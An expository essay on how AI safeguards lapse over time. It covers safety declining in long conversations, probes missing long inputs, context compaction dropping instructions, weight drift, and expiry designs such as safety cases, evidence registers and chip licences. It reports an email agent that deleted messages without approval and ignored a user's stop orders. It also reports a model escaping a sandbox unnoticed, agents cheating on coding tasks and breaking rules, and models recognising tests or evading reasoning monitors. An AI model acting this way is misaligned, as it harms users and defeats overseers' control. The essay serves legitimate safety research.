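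### Safe behaviour at the first reply and the fifty-first

The original ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words of a conversation, so it lost the start after a few exchanges. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that some models can now use more than a million tokens. The earlier limit had restricted how far a conversation could influence a model, so developers had less reason to ask how long a safeguard needed to last.

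A model's reply depends on everything in its context window, including its own earlier replies, so any small concessions it has already made become part of the pattern it continues. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the effect in three openly available models. One copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful aim, and another copy answered. A classifier then labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

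| Model and subject | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, most of the fall came within the first six replies. A one-reply test would have found very little of the problem, but extending it to six replies would have found most of it.

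The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful later in the conversations, yet the replies kept getting worse. This suggests the replies depended on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, though the classifier may have missed harmful aims that were mildly worded. The study used only two starting prompts, one classifier and fairly small models, and few real users are as persistent as the simulated one.

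*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of a real conversation and had them write the next reply. The conversations came from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Given 350 more of the earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. With controls for how often the same behaviour had already appeared in the conversation, an extra 100 messages raised relationship-related behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, by about 6 percentage points and delusion-related behaviour by about 4, but had no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm. The sample was small, and the models had to continue conversations that GPT-4o had mostly written.

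Longer conversations weaken protections in some models but not others. Nicholls and colleagues showed five models none, 50 turns or all 116 turns of the same conversation, in which a chatbot encouraged a fictional user's delusions. Human raters scored the models' answers to a set of worrying messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as they saw more of the conversation. With more of the conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, sometimes taking responsibility for the chatbot's earlier mistakes. A short test would have overestimated the first group's safety and underestimated the second's. One constructed conversation cannot show how common either pattern is, but it shows that the decline is avoidable.

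General quality may be harder to maintain than safety. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support, found that every system it examined did considerably worse in 40-turn conversations than in 20-turn ones.

### Gemini detectors that missed long inputs

Google DeepMind found a similar problem in its monitors. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe takes far less compute than having a second model read every conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens.

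| Detector | Attacks missed in short inputs | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the worst result. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average score is above zero. The average is +0.5 in a 400-token input, which triggers the alarm, but −0.99 in a 100,000-token input, which does not.

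The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average for each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The request in the example would score +5 however much other text surrounded it. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Taking the highest score can cause more false alarms on longer inputs, because they contain more stretches that could score highly by accident. If each stretch independently had a one in ten million chance of a false alarm, an input of 1,000 tokens would cause one about 0.01% of the time and an input of a million tokens about 10% of the time. Kramár and colleagues tested one design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, and it flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The rolling-window probe kept this rate low, but a company still needs to test it on long harmless inputs to choose its alarm threshold.

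Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, so a detector that can handle one very long input may miss attacks in a long conversation.

### How compaction removes an instruction

During compaction, the model usually writes the summary that replaces the earlier part of a long session. Any instruction missing from the summary is lost unless it is also stored elsewhere.

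On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how an agent running on the software OpenClaw had deleted her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". It started deleting email and ignored the messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

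Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue, too, attributes the deletions to compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and wrote that she might have missed one.

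The test inbox had served as an evaluation, but its result held only while the session fitted in the context window. Once the session outgrew the window, the protection stopped working and the agent could continue without it.

An experiment based on the case supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar task and instruction in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction, but made unauthorised deletions in 30 sessions afterwards. The compaction summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent made unauthorised deletions in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8%).

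Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern across seven models, each working under a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company". The models never broke a rule while its full text was in their context, but broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. Tests that paired different agents and summarizing models showed that the choice of summarizing model mattered most. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4. A developer who tests only the agent would miss this weakness, because it comes from the summarizing model.

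Summaries tend to lose prohibitions because an agent can continue its task without them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next summary. The summaries lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. In the researchers' own experiments, two of the models scored about as well on long tasks no matter how often compaction occurred, even as rules disappeared. A company that judges compaction by whether the agent finishes its work is therefore unlikely to notice the loss.

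### One instruction, twenty summaries

A long job can involve many compactions, and each summary is based on the one before. If an instruction survives each compaction with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of surviving n of them is:

P = p^n

An instruction with a 95% chance of surviving each summary (p = 0.95) has about a 36% chance of surviving to the end of a job with 20 summaries (n = 20).

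| Chance of surviving one summary | After 5 summaries | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 81% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

To keep an instruction through twenty summaries with 95% probability, each one would have to preserve it about 99.7% of the time.

Twenty compactions per run is realistic for some systems. When Salle and colleagues set the software to compact at 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's models did so 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, they averaged no more than two. A larger window therefore protects instructions by reducing the number of compactions, even if the summaries are no better.

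The formula is too simple for a mixture of models and instructions. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. If every compaction had removed rules at the same rate as the first, under 3% of the rules would have survived all ten, but about 36% did. Some models keep rules much better than others, so the average combines cases where p is close to one with cases where it is close to zero. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules does not explain why they started.

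### Keeping the rule outside the summary

The simplest fix is to keep the instruction out of the text that the software summarises. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when a rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which the software preserved. When the same rule came from a user, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points. Copying the rule back in after every compaction reduced violations to zero in Chen's main experiment and took about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of users' instructions by using a separate program to find them and attach them to the summary.

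Another proposal is to shorten the history without rewriting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss. It bases this partly on an earlier coding study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summaries. But Salle and colleagues note that both methods in that study kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the five latest turns, without rewriting them, and lost all the instructions they had placed at the start.

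A model can fail to follow an instruction even when it is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the email instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted messages without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

A permission check outside the model does not depend on the model's text. Yue's email account could have allowed the agent to read messages but not delete them, or held every deletion until she approved it. Such a rule cannot be lost when the conversation is summarized, and it works the same way however many actions the agent has taken.

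The check has to cover every route to the action. Yue's agent was running commands in a terminal, so a check on a single delete button might not have stopped it. The software also has to recognise what the rule forbids. It can block a purchase over $100 or an email to an outside address, but it would struggle to enforce "don't sound pushy". Instructions like that have to stay in the text, so agents need both software checks and written instructions. Permissions can go out of date too, but an operator can give them an expiry date.

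### Models that keep learning after release

In all these cases, the model's weights stay fixed while the text around them changes. The Oxford AIGI essay considers what would happen if the weights changed too. Developers normally train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, so the model people use is the one that was tested. Under continual learning, a model updates its weights as people use it, so after some months they have a different model from the one evaluators tested.

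Such a model could become unsafe without an attack. The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason for their request, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns, and nothing prevents new learning from overwriting that training.

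AIGI suggests drift bounds, which would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and to be tested again if it moved too far. Measuring from the tested state is important because small changes can add up. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when tested, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. Comparing each day with the previous one would show almost no change, but after 100 days the rate would be 88%. A limit of two points from the tested state would require a new test after 20 days.

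Nobody has settled what distance to measure. A small change in the weights could have a large effect on safety. Anthropic, for example, assumed in its 2023 policy that anyone could remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Measuring behaviour is more direct, but covers only the situations in the test. A model that learns from every interaction might also learn to pass the tests. Developers could avoid that by testing a frozen copy, though the result would again describe only one moment. AIGI hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but concedes that mature methods for this do not exist.

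The main counterargument is that frozen models remained the norm. The essay acknowledged in January 2026 that continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models, and called it "pretty far by AI timelines". Consistent with this, leading developers were still releasing numbered versions late in the year, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. But a version number does not prove that the weights stay fixed between releases, and Nicholls and colleagues note that providers sometimes make minor updates without announcing them.

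Agents with frozen weights can also drift through their stored memory. AIGI treats memory as the easier case because people can delete a harmful document. That works only if they notice the problem, and software that condenses old memories can introduce new problems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, condensing kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. A test that starts with an empty memory would not reveal this problem.

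## How to find and test hidden expiry conditions

A company will test its agent with a full memory only if somebody notices that the usual test assumes an empty one. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to find assumptions like this. They first asked developers to list them, and later suggested linking each one to a measurement or a part of the system. Most of these proposals have not been implemented, but testers can already check some of the assumptions.

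### Asking developers to declare their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart listed ten assumptions in *Declare and Justify*, which appeared in November 2024. Three of them concern a model that already exists:

- The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

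The other seven assumptions concern future models. Three repeat the assumptions above for new dangers and for early warning signs. The other four are that the warning signs always come before the danger, that the gap between them is large enough for the next test to fall inside it, that developers track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

Outside experts would review the published list and the justification for each item. Developers could still run evaluations whose assumptions they couldn't justify, but couldn't cite the results as evidence of safety.

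A developer can use the list to check whether each assumption is true, but to find its expiry condition, they also have to ask what event would make it false. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example for the third assumption. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone relying on the 5% figure therefore needed to watch for new methods as well as new models.

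A danger may follow its warning sign sooner than expected, or arrive without one. More frequent testing helps only in the first case.

### Linking claims to live measurements

In 2024, AISI adopted a British defence standard's definition of a safety case, which covers a system's safety "for a given application in a given environment". The definition specifies a use and a setting but no time period. AISI did expect the arguments to change. It thought tests showing a lack of ability were enough for the models of the time, but that much more capable models might need other evidence.

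In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers revise with partly automated software as a system changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the proposal links claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators.

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a monitor catches at least 80% of staged sabotage, and this claim supports the conclusion that human reviewers will see most real sabotage. The developer repeats the staged attacks every week. After an update to the agent, the monitor catches only 70% of them. The software marks the claim about the monitor as unsupported, along with the conclusion about the reviewers that depends on it. Somebody has to repair the argument or withdraw the approval.

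Weekly measurements are especially useful when a company builds on another company's model. Lee and colleagues point out that the provider may update the model without notice. The company may then not know that its evidence no longer applies, but the measurements could still reveal the update's effect.

The method works only for claims that somebody can measure. An indicator can also stay within its limits after it has become meaningless, for instance because the model has learned to recognise the weekly test.

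Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. Lee and colleagues suggest, as one pattern, accepting an update if its safety results show no statistically significant decline from the previous version. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the next version refuses 94%. With 500 test requests for each version, a difference that small would usually not be significant. After eight such updates, the model would refuse only 87%. Lee and colleagues also want indicators to stay within bounds set in advance, which would catch the decline as long as nobody moves the bounds with each version.

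### What reviewers found in Google DeepMind's safety case

Finding hidden assumptions in a real safety case can take months. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the outside review of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety case, published in April 2026. That is about four months of full-time work in total. They had only limited contact with Google DeepMind.

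Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, and built three arguments against the case. Many of the problems they later developed were already in their combined lists of initial doubts. A developer without four months to spare could therefore learn a good deal by asking several experienced people to read a safety case separately.

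Google DeepMind limited its safety case to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers considered this limit informal because it did not depend on measurable criteria. It was also too short for a review like theirs to be of much use. The safety case appeared in May 2025, so the four months ended around September, seven months before the review came out. Even reviewers who started on the day of publication would have used up three of the four months.

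The reviewers wanted the case to include a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The case holds as long as a model lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. If a successor showed situational awareness, the conclusion would still follow, but it would depend entirely on the stealth tests. The developer could therefore review the case when a model gains one of these abilities and withdraw it when a model has both.

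Some of the reviewers' doubts had nothing to do with time. The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires stealth, because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone hiding anything. If they are right, the safety case was unsound from the start, so a better expiry date would not fix it.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field. Feakins, Habli and Morgan also found significant limitations in alignment researchers' work on safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), even where that work draws explicitly on older safety engineering.

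### A register of evidence and what it depends on

Aviation has a stricter default for the software tools that companies use when certifying aircraft software, requiring the company to prove that a tool's old approval still applies. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the rules. If neither the tool nor its environment has changed, the approval carries over. If the environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must work out which parts of the approval it has to renew.

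Zietsman argues that the documents governing AI systems, such as system prompts, have the opposite default and stay in force until somebody changes them. He is promoting his own framework for such documents, and his claim that no regulator requires them to state when they expire is very broad. The contrast in defaults is still useful, because a team has little reason to look for changes unless it has to prove that its evidence still applies.

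In November 2026, Srivastava, an independent researcher, proposed an Evidence Validity Register that treats changes to AI systems in a more graduated way. Each piece of evidence gets a record with these fields:

- the claim it supports, with links to the tests
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and monitoring
- the operating conditions, the date, the owner and the uncertainty
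- a review date and, optionally, a hard expiry date
- the events that end its validity and the reassessment they require
- the approvals that rely on it, and the components it depends on

When a component changes, the effect on the record depends on the size of the change and on how strongly the evidence depends on that component.

| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the component | Component is relevant | Component is peripheral |
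|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the team must repeat the test before anyone uses the evidence for new decisions, though the evidence can support an existing approval until a set deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim.

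A company planned to trust the January cyberattack test until July. If the test's record listed the model's tools as a critical dependency, adding a browser in February would count as a major change and invalidate the result that month. But somebody has to decide that the change is major. If the engineers, who may be the people who most want to start using the browser, called it a patch, the register would require only a review.

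Srivastava treats an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. This rule doesn't solve the harder problem of an incomplete list. Suppose a record names the model and its tools but omits the software that summarises long sessions. A change to that software would not affect the record, because only declared dependencies count. A developer could close this gap by requiring every record to give an answer for every kind of component, even if the answer is "does not depend on this".

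The register also does not account for the cumulative effect of many small changes. Fifty patches to a relevant component would not affect it, even if together they amounted to a new system. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change.

Nobody has tested the register in practice. Srivastava demonstrated it on an invented customer service agent with four records. A major model change invalidated one record, required a retest of another and a review of a third, and did not affect the fourth. That is much less work than repeating every test, but real systems have far more records, and nobody knows how much work maintaining them would take. The register also depends on people having written things down, as does the nuclear industry's list of time-limited analyses.

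Each record still needs a review date. *The AI Evaluability Gap* recommends basing the interval on how fast that kind of evidence has gone out of date, rather than on the calendar. Suppose a company repeats 40 tests after three months and finds that 10 results no longer hold. If results expire at a constant rate, about 9% expire each month. To keep at least 90% of its results valid, the company would have to repeat the tests about every five weeks.

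### A worked inventory

A useful inventory needs less detail than Srivastava's register. The table below applies four questions to eight measures discussed so far.

| Measure | What it assumes | Expiry condition | Who would notice | What happens on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | The next models still lack stealth or situational awareness | A successor has both | The company's testers, at the next regular test | The case stands until then |
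| METR's time horizon, used as an upper limit on ability | Models fail enough of the long tasks | A model passes 16 hours on the tasks of May 2026 | METR, which posted a notice | Releases that relied on the limit continue |
| Anthropic's periodic risk report | Permissions and monitoring stay as described | Staff give internal agents wider permissions | Anthropic's staff; outsiders perhaps only in the next report | The agents keep running |
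| California's threshold of 10^26 operations | The most dangerous models take the most computation to train | A developer trains a dangerous model with less | Possibly nobody outside the company | The model stays outside the law |
| A monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 1,500 reviews a day | Traffic stays below 1.5 million conversations a day | Traffic exceeds that number | Reviewers, from the backlog | Conversations with unread alerts continue |
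| OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning | Models write out hard reasoning and cannot easily control what they write | A new model reasons well without writing, or controls the text | OpenAI's researchers, from their tests | OpenAI released the model with weaker monitoring |
| A user's instruction that an email agent must wait for approval | The session fits in the context window | A summary omits the instruction | The user, when messages disappear | The agent deletes email without asking |
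| Deleting logs after 30 days | Staff discover an intrusion within 30 days | An intrusion goes unnoticed for longer | Investigators, when they look for the logs | The earliest records are gone |

All eight measures fail open. METR and OpenAI had tests that could show when their assumptions stopped holding, but neither had a rule that would automatically restrict a model in response.

The fourth column is probably the best guide to where to start. The email user and the investigators learn of the expiry only after the damage is done, and in California perhaps nobody outside the company learns of it at all. An organisation making its own inventory should name a person in that column rather than write "the company", because nobody will notice an expiry unless someone has the job of looking for it.

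Several of these limits were easy to find in advance. The monitor's limit takes one division to calculate, and testing the email agent on a large inbox would have revealed the problem.

### Moving the clock forward

The simplest test is to set the date on a copy of the system forward by a month, six months and a year, and see what still runs. Anything whose approval has expired by then should have stopped. Testers can also leave a system running longer than usual. A test of 100 hours would have exposed the Patriot's clock error, and Boeing found the 787's 248-day counter in the laboratory before it caused an accident.

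The date can also affect an AI model directly. Many open models come with software that inserts the current date into hidden text before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this date in tests of six models. When they replaced one plausible date with another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall scores changed by only about two percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out.

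The researchers also set monitors on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to flag 1% of harmless prompts on one date, then changed the date without adjusting the alarm setting. On some dates in December and January, the monitors missed between 3.7% and 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4%. In another experiment, they took 786 jailbreaks that had worked on the same model on one date and tried them on eight others. More than half failed on at least one of those dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. A developer who retried a jailbreak on only one date and saw it fail could wrongly conclude that a fix had worked.

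These are fluctuations, not a steady decline, and the monitor result comes from one small model. Still, testers could mistake them for real changes in a model, or miss a real change because of them. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used evaluation software packages fixes the date by default, and they recommend that testers fix and record it. Fixing the date makes test runs comparable, but people will use the model on many dates, so testers should also repeat safety tests with several dates and choose alarm settings that work on the worst of them.

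### Raising length and volume

A company can't test a model on as many requests as its users will send, but it can sometimes forecast what would happen. A model may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still comply once in a million attempts. So in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model complies with each request in a test set, instead of just recording whether it complied once.

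Most of the danger comes from the riskiest requests, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only the riskiest 1 in n requests reach or exceed. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows this rule when n is large:

−ln Q(n) = C / n^k

The method estimates the constants C and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test. A simplified example with two measured points illustrates the forecast. In the table, each tenfold increase in requests reduces −ln Q(n) by a third.

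| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the testers had simply sent each of the 1,000 requests once, they would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

The same formula can give a test an expiry condition. Suppose the company will accept a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 for its riskiest request. The forecast reaches that limit at about 5,100 requests, after which the company needs a better safeguard or a new decision about the risk.

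When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of comparisons, the method underestimated the highest risk about a third of the time, so a company should set its limit well below the calculated number. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send later, and attackers have good reason to send different ones.

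The forecast covers the number of requests, not the length of a conversation, so testers need to test length separately. They can keep doubling the length until the protection fails or they pass the longest session the product allows. Most of the decline in safety in Salmani and Lewis's experiment came within six replies, which suggests starting with short extensions. For agents, testers should also count how often the software summarises the session, because a rule may survive one summary but be lost in the fifth.

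### Swapping in a stronger model

Testers can find out whether a protection depends on the current model's limits by keeping the protection fixed and replacing the model. AISI's sandbox experiments did something close to this, and Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in a much larger share of its attempts than earlier models did. Testers should also swap the supporting models, because one agent in Chen's compaction experiments broke its rules far more often when another model wrote its summaries.

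Next year's model doesn't exist yet, but testers can partly make up for this by giving the current model advantages it would not normally have, such as more attempts, better tools or a description of how the monitor works. Better tools alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's results from 5% to 71%. A monitor that fails against a model with these advantages may well fail against an ordinary successor. Success is weaker evidence that the monitor will keep working, because a new model may have abilities that no tool could give the old one.

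Developers can also compare what they predicted about successors in an older model's safety case with the models they later built. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts. Each new model is a chance to build that record, if developers wrote down their predictions beforehand.

### Rehearsing a lapse

The last test is to let a protection expire on purpose. On an isolated copy of a system, the team might switch off a monitor, remove an instruction from an agent's context or let a test result pass its expiry date. It then records whether the activity stops, how long it takes someone to notice and how long it takes to restore the protection.

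Srivastava recommends forcing controls, including the monitor itself, to fail under realistic conditions, and planting errors to see whether human reviewers catch them at their normal workload. In his invented example, staff intervened in time in all ten drills, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still extends down to 69%. A few successful drills therefore provide little evidence about rare failures, though a single failed drill can reveal a problem the team needs to fix.

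A real lapse can expose the same kinds of problems as a rehearsal, but with more harm. When the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed in 2025, companies did not know whether Congress would restore their legal protection retroactively. A rehearsal among companies and officials could have raised that question before the deadline.

Rehearsals should include the people who decide whether to halt a job. OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that doesn't include the time staff take to notice an expired protection and agree to stop. If that takes six hours, the fast shutdown makes little difference.

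### What nobody thought to list

A list of assumptions cannot include one that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this problem will grow as models become more capable. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might find a biological threat that no human expert has considered, and evaluators would not know to test for it.

The objection is correct but applies to fewer failures than it might seem. The Army knew of the Patriot's clock error before the attack on Dhahran, and Ariane's engineers had considered the type of error that destroyed their rocket. Neither group worked out when the danger would become serious, and a list with an expiry condition for each item would have helped them.

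Developers can also estimate how many assumptions their lists leave out, using a method from ecology for counting animals. Suppose two reviewers work separately, and one finds 12 hidden assumptions while the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's assumptions. If that reviewer also found half of all the assumptions, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious assumptions and miss the subtle ones. If the lists barely overlap, the team should keep looking.

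Some protections work without anyone naming the cause of a failure. Under the aviation rule for software tools, an approval ends when the environment changes unless the company shows that the new environment is equivalent, so nobody has to predict how the change might cause harm. With a fixed review date, people check again even if they haven't noticed a change. Live measurements can reveal that a protection has weakened before anyone knows why.

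None of these methods would catch an assumption that fails without a visible change or a worse measurement, as when a model becomes able to recognise a test. Safety then depends on limits outside the model, such as an email agent's lack of permission to delete messages.

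## How to design expiry so that a lapse is safe

An email agent that has never had permission to delete messages can't delete any until someone grants that permission, so nobody has to restrain it. Expiry dates can make other permissions work the same way. If a team forgets to renew a permission, it lapses and the system fails closed. The designer has to decide in advance whether the system will continue, do less or stop when the evidence supporting a permission expires, and who must act to change that.

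### Web certificates

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches that the site's operator controls its address. Every certificate has an end date, after which the browser shows a warning instead of the page, regardless of what the operator or issuer wants.

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of TLS certificates from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 (DigiCert, *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*) and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

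Web certificates are given short lifetimes mainly because the facts they record can change after the day of issue. If a web address changes hands, its former owner may still hold a certificate that browsers accept. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, and in some cases must do so within 24 hours, but revocation works only if several parties act and the browser receives the update in time. The CA/Browser Forum reports that issuers don't always revoke on time, even when they know exactly which certificates are affected, but it calls end dates "incredibly reliable". Shorter lifetimes also help the industry replace a weak encryption method quickly, because the old certificates soon expire.

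The ballot also reduces how old the evidence behind a certificate can be. After checking who controlled an address, issuers could previously rely on the result for 398 days, and that limit will fall to 10 days. A certificate could therefore depend on a check that was 796 days old when the certificate expired. From March 2029, the maximum will be 57 days.

Helme reproduces the objections of four issuers that abstained, which included the cost to website operators and doubts that everyone would be ready. One of them, TWCA, saw no way to show users how much risk a 100-day certificate would carry. It also warned that operators who failed to automate renewal might give up encryption, because browsers show a much smaller warning for an unencrypted site than for an expired certificate. Helme thinks this is unrealistic for websites. It could be a serious problem in a voluntary scheme for AI, though,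 because companies may not apply for approval if a lapse would leave them worse off than never having been approved.

Akamai, which sells web security services, estimates that renewing certificates every 47 days instead of yearly creates nine times as much work, more than people can manage with spreadsheets. Operators can't avoid this work by extending a certificate themselves, because the browser checks the expiry date. Ristić reports in *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days* that Apple forced issuers to accept a 398-day limit in 2020, when they refused to shorten lifetimes voluntarily.

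### Chip licences that run out

Several researchers have proposed similar controls for AI chips. CNAS (2024) outlined a security module that would block a data-centre chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (its built-in software) and, where required, a current operating licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update:

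1. A regulator signs a small file that allows one particular chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles.
2. The chip verifies the signature and records the licence's number, so that the owner can't use it twice.
3. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs.
4. At zero, it halts and checks for another licence.

A licence for 10^15 cycles, the amount in Petrie's example, would last almost eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The regulator can stop the chip by issuing no more licences.

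An owner could store spare licences so that a slow renewal doesn't interrupt work. But the spares would also keep the chip running after the regulator had decided to stop it, for about a month if the owner had four. Owners could save licences up because they are measured in cycles and have no end date. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that an owner has used the earlier licences before issuing more.

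A chip could also slow down instead of halting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A one-day job would then take 100 days, which would make training a large model impractical, but the owner could probably still retrieve data.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents chip licences as a future option if the risks warrant them or a chip's owner is less trusted. In 2024, Petrie thought existing chips might support a simple version within a year. In 2026, Ansari still thought a version that could resist a hostile state needed research, and cited an estimate of up to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four to deploy them widely.

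Many countries would object to a foreign government being able to switch off their chips. Sharing that power among several governments helps, but if all of them must approve a renewal, any one can still stop the chips by refusing or not replying. Requiring unanimous agreement to disable the chips instead would let any one government keep them running. Ansari lists the unresponsive government as an open problem.

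The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, was still moving through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The location checks favoured by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, could not disable a chip, so they would not work as renewable licences.

### Permissions that end with their evidence

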